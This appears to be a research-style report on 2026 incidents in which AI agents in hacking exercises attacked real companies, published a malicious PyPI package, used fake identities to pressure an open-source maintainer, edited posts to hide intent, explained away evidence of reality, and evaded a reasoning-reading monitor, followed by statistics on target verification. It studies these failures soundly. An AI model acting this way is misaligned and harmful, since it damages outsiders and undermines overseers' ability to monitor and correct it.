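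The agent began searching because it could not finish its task. The Patriot missile that hit the F/A-18 in 2003 may also have been searching for a target it could not find. A system that keeps searching when its assigned target is unavailable will tend to accept the nearest substitute unless something stops it.

### Real, and supposedly authorised

Anthropic examined how the model interpreted its situation by cutting off the recorded session at various points during the attack, inserting a question and collecting many answers. The model answered yes 89 percent of the time when asked whether the company was a real operating business, and 75 percent of the time when asked whether its access to the system was authorised. It was unsure in all its other answers.

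Verifying a target requires identifying what it is and confirming that it is the assigned target and that attacking it is permitted. Opus 4.7 mostly identified what it had found correctly, as a real company with real users, but it was wrong to think that the company was its assigned target and that it had permission to attack. The crew of the Vincennes would probably have held fire if they had known that the aircraft was an airliner. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real and continued, so better recognition of real systems would not have been enough to stop it.

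Anthropic also asked the model how likely it was that the system was each of several things. On average, it gave 47 percent to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27 percent to a system built for the exercise, and 25 percent to a real company with no connection to it. If those numbers reflect how the model weighed its choices, it accepted a one-in-four chance of attacking an unconnected company. Going ahead would then make sense only if the harm to that company counted for less than three times the value of the flag, and a flag in an exercise is worth very little compared with hundreds of people's private data.

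The model called the company real 89 percent of the time but gave a 27 percent chance that its system was built for the exercise, so it may not have a single settled view. The numbers are averages over many answers, and Anthropic found that the wording of a question changed the replies.

In one exchange near the end of the run, the model put the probability that it was authorised at 95 percent, because it counted taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise with a set target as authorisation. Anthropic then asked who specifically had given permission, whether that permission covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it could not identify any. In every sample, the model answered that it had no such permission. It also said that it should have stopped when it realised the site was real, and listed actions it should not have taken, including the deletion.

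The 100 percent figure shows that the model could apply the correct rule once someone raised it. It does not show that the model had known all along that it lacked permission, because the second question strongly hints at the right answer. But when Anthropic replayed key moments of the attack, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in its written reasoning in only 1.5 percent of re-runs. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 also failed to ask about their target, but an officer on the radio could have answered them. No human took part in the agent's session, so the agent would have had to raise the question itself and stop when it found no answer.

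### Changing the evidence

Asking a model about its actions doesn't show what would change them, so Anthropic tested that by resampling, which means re-running the model from a chosen point in the recorded session, often after editing the evidence it saw. Another AI model graded whether Opus 4.7 went on to act against the real site.

| Evidence added to the session | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Total |
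|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As Anthropic expected, the registration record made almost no difference, because the model had already identified the company as real. The banner reduced action against the site by two thirds and nearly eliminated the more aggressive kind. The operator's note stopped all action against the site. The model's behaviour therefore depended much more on information about permission than on further evidence that the company existed.

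The percentages are imprecise because the samples are limited. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/48, so Anthropic probably used 48 re-runs for each condition, or a multiple of 48. With 48, the results for no edit and the registration record differ by a single re-run. The drop to 23 percent is much too large to be due to chance. Zero out of 48 could still mean a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

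The two effective cues also test different abilities. An operator's note is an order, so the zero result shows that the model obeyed a direct prohibition, but not whether it could work out the limits of its permission. The banner tests judgement better because it came from the target. However, a model that stops only when it sees a banner will treat the many real sites without one as permitted targets. The remaining 23 percent is hard to interpret because the "read" category includes both public pages and users' private data.

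Each re-run also began after more than 1,800 attack actions, and in re-runs that lasted several steps, another AI model simulated the computer's responses. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates. It also found, in all three incidents it studied in depth, that a reminder about scope became less effective after the model took a few more steps. A prohibition that works perfectly when given just before an attack might therefore work less well when given at the start of a session lasting 10 hours or more.

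Newer models did better at the point where Opus 4.7 discovered the company. Opus 4.7 declined to go ahead on the next step about 17 percent of the time, compared with just under half for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and about 82 percent for Mythos 5.1. This comparison covers one step in a history that another model had written, so it is only a rough guide to what those models would do in a whole exercise.

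### The set-up or the model?

In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the model and passes its commands to the computer.) On this view, the models attacked real systems because the prompt had led them to think everything was simulated. That explanation did not fit Opus 4.7. According to the same July report, the model recognised the system as real in all four runs, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

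The September report calls the attack reckless, which is the better description. The attack could not have done harm without the faulty set-up, since a sealed network would have protected the company whatever the model did. But most runs stayed inside the simulation, and the company was real and had no stated role in the exercise, which was reason enough to stop. Anthropic still rates Opus 4.7's conduct as less worrying than that of Mythos 5, which published malicious software while calling the real internet a simulation. Opus 4.7's response to the banner supports that ranking, because a model that changes course when it learns it lacks permission should be easier to correct.

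Anthropic was investigating its own product, and to protect the victims it did not release the Opus 4.7 sessions with its July report. It has since agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

Monitoring could have limited the damage. Anthropic calculated that a filter it offers with its coding product would have blocked 55 percent of Opus 4.7's actions. In a few re-runs, the model generally stopped attacking the real company after the filter blocked it. Anthropic does not use that filter in hacking tests because it flags too many of the attacks the tests require. Irregular likewise says its logs are full of suspicious activity by design. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before selling such tests.

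An attack on the right target can look exactly like an attack on the wrong one, so a monitor that only recognises attacks cannot tell them apart. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no access, because an instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor.

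### A model that tried to give up

A fourth incident came to light in September. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that it happened in January 2026 and that Anthropic's first review missed the batch of records containing it. The incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a copy saved before training finished. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

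The model was working on a different exercise in Irregular's environment. It accidentally gave its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. The model detected this and tried to end the task with the command meant for that, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its own harness. The model tried to stop seven more times during the session.

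In between, the agent looked for other permitted ways to reach the target, then for a way out of the network. It found a machine belonging to an outside organisation and described that machine as part of the exercise. It gained full control of the machine, collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. It stopped when it used up its text allowance.

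This model referred to its targets as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its written reasoning steps, and in none did it question whether it had permission. It did not argue that the internet was a simulation, and unlike Opus 4.7, it did not knowingly attack a real company. It came close to the truth once, when it wrote that the machines were probably not part of its challenge and might be random rented servers. It later returned to the idea that they belonged to the exercise, partly because they had all started at the same time. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it never chose an unrelated third party as the machines' most likely owner, and it always said it was authorised.

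Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to stop. Those attempts are good evidence that it would accept failure if it could, but weaker evidence that it cared about outsiders, since it could have stayed within the exercise until its allowance ran out. A working way to quit might still have prevented the attack. When Anthropic re-ran the research model from another of the incidents with a usable command for ending an impossible task and a promise of no penalty, the model quit within four steps of losing its target every time.

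## AI agents that explained away signs of a real target

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company and attacked it anyway. In three other cases in 2026, AI agents attacked real systems or people while describing them as part of a simulation. Two come from the same set of Anthropic exercises as the Opus 4.7 attack, and the third comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

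The agents had plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real, so investigators tried to find out whether they had misread it or would have attacked regardless of what it showed. Better information should stop an agent that has misidentified its target, but it will not help if the agent would attack whatever the target is.

### A malicious package on the public internet

Anthropic asked its Claude Mythos 5 model to break into a fictional company and told it, wrongly, that it had no internet access. After about 30 actions inside the exercise, the model found login details that gave it a connection to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reconstructs what the model did next.

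By about action 70, the model planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and wait for the fictional company to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution but considers it plausible. But anyone could install the package from the real PyPI, so the model could not control whom it would attack.

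The model took more than 1,300 actions trying to get an account that would let it publish. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, neither of which is likely to be part of a capture-the-flag exercise. When it published the package, 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. One company's machine exposed login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session timed out while the model was preparing another. Who happened to install the package limited the damage, and the model didn't control that.

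### The same evidence in and out of context

Throughout the session, the model treated signs of the real internet as signs of a good simulation. It described the security companies' machines as scripted actors in the exercise. It noted that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated and continued.

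To test whether the model could recognise such signs, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the computer had returned during the session, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79 percent of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called only three responses, or 1 percent, real. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 percent.

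The comparison is not quite even. Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model was busy with its task, and that difference could explain the 27 percent. The copies also had not read the prompt, which said there was no internet access and so gave the original model a legitimate reason to start out sceptical.

But the realistic responses the model received should soon have outweighed that reason. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic response was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the responses were independent, seven of them would multiply the odds in favour of the real internet by 2⁷ = 128, making it the more likely explanation. Actual responses are not independent, since a good simulation would get many details right together, but the model received far more than seven.

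The agent avoided the conclusion that its target was real by assuming an ever more elaborate simulation. A perfect replica of the internet would return the same responses as the internet, so no response could be evidence against the simulation. Such a replica would also be extremely hard to build, whereas a badly configured connection is an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic also paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. That figure dropped to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real was growing. This resembles "scenario fulfilment", the Navy's explanation for the false reports that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending.

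When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent of these cases. In 56 percent, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. In one exchange, it had put the chance of a real target at 5 percent, but when challenged it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent, although it had received no new information about the target.

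The model also admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13 percent otherwise. The difference is modest, but the target was real in both conditions, so something other than the evidence was affecting the answers.

### Facts, orders and fading reminders

Anthropic then resampled the session from action 67, when the model was about to commit to its plan, after editing the preceding response to include signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information. The edit raised the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45 percent. In one re-run, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation,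 and that it was "proceeding regardless".

An explicit statement had much more effect. When the response included a line stating that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of re-runs it began looking for a simulated way to upload it. Looking for a simulated route respects the difference between real and simulated targets, but it relies on the model to judge again which is which, and the model had just got that wrong.

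Reminders about scope also worked, but only briefly. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It then measured how often the model stopped immediately, based on how many turns the model had taken since the message.

| Turns between the reminder and the re-run | Re-runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
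| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started. The experiment may exaggerate how quickly reminders stop working. If the intervening turns came from the original recording, the model was reading a history in which it seemed to have already ignored the reminder, and it may have continued that pattern. A reminder given during a live session might stay effective for longer.

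### A research model that tested its surroundings

The second case involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. It was working on its exercise as intended until the test environment shut down the target machine, which was set to run for only 24 hours. The model then searched for its target and ended up on the public internet.

Unlike Mythos 5, it ran experiments to find out whether this internet was real. It deliberated for roughly 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Security certificates matched the genuine ones, but a well-known public data store seemed to be missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

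Anthropic again showed the observations one by one to a separate copy of the model, which judged that 66 percent of them pointed to the real internet, compared with 31 percent for the original model. The original had called 38 percent signs of a simulation and 24 percent ambiguous, and had taken no position on the rest. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75 percent of the time, so its original mistake was not a fluke.

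The gap between 66 and 31 percent is much smaller than Mythos 5's. But Anthropic measured it only while the research model was actively considering the question, which Mythos 5 hardly did, so the figures are not an exact measure of how much more biased Mythos 5 was.

The research model then searched the network around its missing target and found machines that belonged to unrelated organisations. It mistook them for targets meant for other competitors, which fitted the idea of an exercise. Even if the machines had been other competitors' targets, they would not have been the one assigned to the model. The model broke into several systems, downloaded files and installed a remote-control program on one of them. More than 450 actions after the first break-in, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

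Anthropic re-ran the session from that point, for up to ten actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of re-runs. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped, so the evidence that the company was real had some effect.

Whether the model would eventually have stopped depends on how independent its decisions were. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would more likely than not have stopped within 130 actions. If the same cause made it continue each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

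The model's actions depended heavily on whether it correctly concluded that its target was real, which it seldom did unaided. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped every time. It stopped 14 percent of the time after a neutral opening and never after an opening that called the internet simulated.

It also acknowledged its bias more readily than Mythos 5. Anthropic told it that it had accepted evidence of a simulation and explained away evidence of reality, and asked whether this was biased. It agreed at least partly in every answer, and in 28 percent it switched to concluding that the internet was real. The question described the fault in detail, so in some answers the model may just have been going along with Anthropic. Still, Mythos 5 often became more certain that nothing was real when Anthropic challenged it.

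### Offering a way to abandon the task

The research model had no way to end an exercise that had become impossible. When Anthropic let it quit if it gave a valid justification, it always quit within four turns of losing its target. In re-runs with the same option that started later, when the model was already considering substitutes for its target and debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time.

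In a related experiment, Anthropic replayed the model's deliberation with only unambiguous evidence of a real internet and no way to quit. The model interpreted the evidence correctly and never attacked the systems it recognized as real, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. Correct identification was not enough because each new candidate gave the model another chance to make the same mistake. A usable exit removes the reason to keep searching, which better evidence can't do because it rules out only one target at a time.

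The experiment used an impossible task, so it does not show how often the same offer would lead a model to abandon one that was merely difficult. That rate would matter to a tester measuring what the model can do.

### Fake identities in a British test

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving one system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

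The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. All 43 involved the same hard exercises, so that rate is a poor guide to how often the model would do so elsewhere.

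In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used these identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. It also tried to trick other AI coding tools into running harmful instructions. When someone publicly questioned its proposal, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

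In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope, which gave it a reason to look outside the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to keep their attacks off the internet, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

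Anthropic's public response changed as the company learned more. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes its first statement, in which Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that by October the company was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

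### Sixteen clarifications about a real person

In its August report, UK AISI could not say when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published on 23 October, introduces a separate investigation of how alignment failures, in which a model does not act as intended or respect its limits, contributed to the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full results in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

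Their main experiment used compaction, in which software replaces the long record of a session with a summary so that the model can keep working. They took a summary from just before Mythos 5 was due to submit the malicious code and changed its description of the maintainers from "personas" to "people". They also added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real outsider with no connection to the exercise, that attacking the project was out of scope, and that doing so would have consequences for real people. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the computer's responses, so nothing reached the real internet.

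Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Allowing for the small sample, the true rate is unlikely to be below about 89 percent.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainers. The model still attacked in three of 25 runs (12 percent). The order reduced attacks far more than the facts had, but that failure rate is high for a direct prohibition. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

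The experiment may have made the model look more indifferent than it was, because the edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, alongside the facts that ruled it out. A model that treats its summary mainly as a plan might follow the plan and neglect the facts. Operators would also usually state the scope in their instructions, not in the model's notes. But agents on long tasks regularly work from such summaries, and an agent that cannot notice a conflict between its plan and its facts is unsafe for that reason alone.

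Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

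### Arguments that all pointed one way

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that could not support its answer. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument and counted how often each appeared. The table lists five.

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of Mythos 5's answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project included a file of instructions for Claude | 90% | Many human developers use Claude to write code |
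| The exercise had to be solvable | 34% | It assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the solution |
| The project matched the exercise's theme | 21% | The model had found it by searching for that theme |
| A real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider | 17% | It assumes that someone had authorised the attack |
| The date was 2026 | 12% | It really was 2026 |

The model reasoned that no real exercise would authorise an attack on an outsider. That is a good reason to stop, but the model used it to conclude that the maintainer could not be an outsider. The argument from the matching theme repeats the error Opus 4.7 made with the company's name.

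None of the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have done so. Lack of ability does not explain the pattern either, because Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. Both these arguments and answers that the maintainer was simulated became more common as the attack went on. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 such runs. It judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and in favour of a link in one.

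Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached the conclusions that would let it finish its task acceptably. They suspect that training may have favoured models that reason this way, because convenient conclusions help to complete tasks. The evidence for that cause is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but the examples did not become more frequent as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

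### Mistaken identity or disregard for identity

In September Anthropic withdrew its July explanation that its incidents were cases of mistaken identity. It said that it had been working quickly to disclose the incidents, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, which it defines as a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

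An agent that attacks because it thinks the target isn't real should stop once it accepts that the target is real, whereas an agent that disregards the target's identity should change what it says about the target but keep attacking.

Mistaken identity explains the research model's behaviour fairly well. The model tested its surroundings, always stopped when its reasoning began from the right premise, and eventually identified a real company as real without help. But the mistake was not innocent, because the model required more evidence to conclude that the internet was real than to conclude that it was simulated.

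Mythos 5's behavior fits disregard better. In Anthropic's experiment, signs of a real system made the model eight times as likely to say that its target might be real, but did not change its actions. In UK AISI's experiment, it attacked a person it would have described as real and out of scope if asked. The main evidence against disregard is that the explicit line about the public internet always stopped the original plan.

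That result seems to conflict with the failure of the 16 clarifications, but differences between the experiments could explain it. Anthropic placed its line in the latest response, before the model had committed to its plan, and then watched for five turns. UK AISI put its clarifications in a summary of past work, when the attack was well under way, and watched for up to 50 turns. The fading effect of the reminders suggests that it matters both when the information arrives and how committed the model already is to the attack. The target's identity probably did influence Mythos 5 somewhat, but only when the information was fresh and impossible to reinterpret. An agent like that would still fail in practice, because evidence about a target usually arrives early, in pieces and with some room for doubt.

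It is less clear whether Mythos 5 internally represented its surroundings as real. Anthropic used an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tool's output included a signal that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can invent content. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. The answer has little bearing on the harm, since the model would have put the same malicious package on PyPI if it had sincerely but carelessly concluded that the environment was simulated.

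METR's findings may help settle some of this. Its agreement with Anthropic began in September for an initial eight weeks, which they can extend. In October, UK AISI was also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. Until METR's conclusions are public, the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the model, and UK AISI, which ran the test. They shared transcripts and discussed their findings but wrote separate reports, and both found biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

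The bias also affects the systems meant to catch an attack. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage and recklessness. They would have caught its other incidents but missed the PyPI attack, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Like the ground controller in Afghanistan in 2014, who confirmed a target by watching video from the bomber's own sensor, these monitors relied on the source they were meant to check. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour in its tests.

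A model's claim to be in a simulation is therefore poor evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that models also make such claims during ordinary work. In 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, OpenAI reported signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model, even when the model says that nothing around it is real.

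## How the reliability of target verification can be measured

Investigators usually examine an attack on the wrong target in great detail, but they seldom know how many similar targets the same crew or AI agent judged correctly. Measuring reliability requires counting both the errors and the correct judgments. It also requires choosing which error rate to measure, because a check that almost never mistakes a friend for an enemy can still be wrong most of the time when it reports an enemy.

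### Two error rates and Bayes' rule

A check on targets has a false-hostile rate, the share of non-hostile objects that it flags, and a missed-hostile rate, the share of real threats that it does not. Neither rate tells an operator how likely a flagged object is to be a threat. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all objects that are hostile. Bayes' rule combines them:

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

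Here *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of hostiles that the check catches, and *f* is the false-hostile rate.

A hypothetical target check catches 99 percent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of friendly ones. One track in 4,000 is hostile, which is close to the ratio of enemy missiles to friendly flights that the Defense Science Board gave for Iraq in 2003. For every 4,000 tracks, the check will flag on average 0.99 hostile tracks and about four friendly ones (3,999 × 0.001), so only about one flag in five will be right.

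Catching more hostiles would hardly help, since even if the check caught all of them, only 20 percent of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-hostile rate to 0.01 percent would raise the share of correct flags to 71 percent. The check is much more trustworthy when it doesn't flag a track, because an unflagged track has only about one chance in 400,000 of being hostile.

If half of all tracks were hostile, 99.9 percent of the same check's flags would be correct. A crew that trains against waves of simulated missiles may therefore learn, correctly, that warnings are nearly always true. That is no longer the case when the crew moves to a sky full of friendly aircraft, even though the equipment has not changed.

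### Why rare errors are hard to measure

The 18 percent fratricide rate that Hawley gave for American Patriot batteries in 2003 comes from only 11 engagements. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from roughly 2 to 52 percent. The figure shows that Patriot had a serious problem, but a sample this small could not show whether a later version had half the fratricide rate.

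An agent can make no errors in a test and still have a true error rate above zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so an error-free test shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After 30 error-free trials, the true rate could still be 10 percent, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 error-free trials.

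Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 flights, or one per 20,500 flights. To show with the same confidence that a repaired system had a lower rate, testers would need more than 60,000 flights without a friendly-fire shootdown, about 50% more than the coalition flew in 30 days of war. That number is enough only if the flights are independent. If one wrong setting can endanger a whole group of aircraft, as may have happened over Kuwait in 2026, thousands of flights under the same settings count as far fewer independent trials.

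Testers can partly get around this problem by separately measuring the steps that lead to a rare error. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, and crews accept one such mistake in 20. Together, these rates imply one fratricide in 20,000 flights, but testers could estimate the first rate from perhaps 10,000 tracked flights and the second from a few hundred simulated warnings. The second estimate is weaker because crews in a simulator are not afraid of dying.

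### What to divide by

The rate calculated from the two Patriot fratricides depends heavily on the denominator. The table uses Hawley's count of engagements and the Defense Science Board's figures for flights and possible observations.

| Denominator | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US batteries | 2 in 11 | When a battery fires, how likely is the target to be friendly? |
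| Missions flown by coalition aircraft | 2 in 41,000 | How much risk does an aircrew take on one flight? |
| Friendly tracks, counting each time a battery could observe an aircraft | 2 in several million | How often does verification fail when it has the chance to? |

The rate per engagement depends partly on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at the defended areas instead of nine, and the batteries had engaged them all and still shot down two friendly jets, the rate would have dropped from 18 percent to about 2 percent, even though the crews would have been no better at recognising friends. The rate per friendly track avoids this distortion, but its denominator is so large that it can make a serious problem look negligible.

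The same choice of denominator arises with AI agents. Anthropic's rate of six attacks in about 141,000 runs includes many runs in which the agent probably never came near a stranger's system. Dividing by actions instead of runs makes an agent look even safer. An agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of leaving its scope at each action has an 18 percent chance of doing so at least once in a run of 2,000 actions.

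### Checks that fail together

A second check reduces errors much less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. If two checks each err 1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.01 percent of cases. If half of each check's errors come from a shared cause, such as a flight schedule that omits some helicopters, both will be wrong in about 0.5 percent of cases, or 50 times as often. A third check with the same weakness would barely lower that figure.

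In the invented example, a second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags from 20 to 99.6 percent if its errors were independent of the first check's. If the second check repeated half of the first's false flags, the share would rise only to about 33 percent.

Testers can measure whether two checks fail independently by giving both the same cases and counting how often they are wrong together. In 1,000 cases, checks with 1 percent error rates should produce about five joint errors if they share half their errors, and probably none if they are independent. A test of that size can reveal heavy overlap, but it cannot prove that the joint error rate is as low as the 0.01 percent expected from independent checks. The cases have to include the conditions that cause shared errors. For example, a test that used accurate schedules would have made the safeguards over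 northern Iraq in 1994 look more independent than they were.

Another method is to remove the information that two checks share. Anthropic did this with the monitor that would have missed Claude Mythos 5's attack through PyPI. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions when its input included the model's reasoning, but about 50 percent when its input was limited to the instructions, commands and results. Hiding the reasoning does not always help, though. In the attack by an internal research model, the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the model had not eventually written about the harm. Running the monitor both ways would cover both cases but produce more false alarms.

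### How people use an imperfect aid

People can still make bad decisions with an identification aid whose error rates are known if they trust it too much or too little. Bryant's *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009) summarises a Canadian military project in which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied this problem with a simulated rifle aid. The real device sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with IFF, the lack of a reply does not prove that the target is an enemy.

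The researchers measured reliance by what people shot at. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell friends from enemies (sensitivity) from how readily they shoot (response bias). A standard measure of sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(share of enemies shot) − *z*(share of friends shot)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A soldier who shoots 90 percent of enemies and 10 percent of friends has a *d*′ of about 2.6. So does one who shoots 98 percent of enemies and about 30 percent of friends. The second soldier recognises targets equally well but shoots more readily.

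Researchers can calculate the best response bias, or how readily a soldier should shoot, from how common enemies are and how bad each error is. Suppose half the people a soldier meets are enemies, and 80 percent of friends but no enemies answer an identification query. Out of 100 people, 50 enemies and 10 friends will be silent, so a silent target is an enemy 83 percent of the time. If both errors are equally bad, the soldier should shoot a silent target unless its appearance is at least five times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. If only 60 percent of friends answer, that figure drops to two and a half. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, then even when 80 percent of friends answer, the soldier should shoot only if the target's appearance is at least twice as likely for an enemy as for a friend. Someone who shoots at silent targets more readily than these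 thresholds justify is relying too heavily on the silence.

Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability for themselves. They trusted the aid more if they thought it was reliable and used it more if they trusted it, but their beliefs about its reliability were not closely related to how they used it. Telling them the true reliability made their trust and reliance more appropriate. In a second experiment, changing how the aid was activated and how it gave its answers affected people's trust in it but generally not their reliance on it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for recording how people use the aid.

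How an aid displays its reliability also matters. In a third experiment, a symbol that faded as the aid became less reliable improved sensitivity. Combining the reliability and the identification in one display also led to more appropriate reliance than showing them separately. Such a display could also be updated as reliability changes. A reliability figure learned in training would have misled the crew of the USS Gettysburg, whose identification systems kept breaking down.

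Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* quotes Jamieson as saying that developers of identification aids "don't want to tell us how reliable they are because that's sensitive information". His group therefore tried to work out how effective an aid must be to help a soldier.

The live-fire experiment in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* had a more realistic task but only 12 participants, all military police. They fired rifles at pop-up targets while wearing goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light. Friendly targets wore standard camouflage and enemies wore tiger stripes. The effect of the aid's reliability on the number of friendly targets they shot depended on how well they could see (*F*(4, 44) = 3.1, *p* = 0.024). The aid did not slow them down by any practical amount. But ten of the 15 targets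 in each scenario were enemies, so the experiment is weak evidence about a battlefield where almost every target is friendly.

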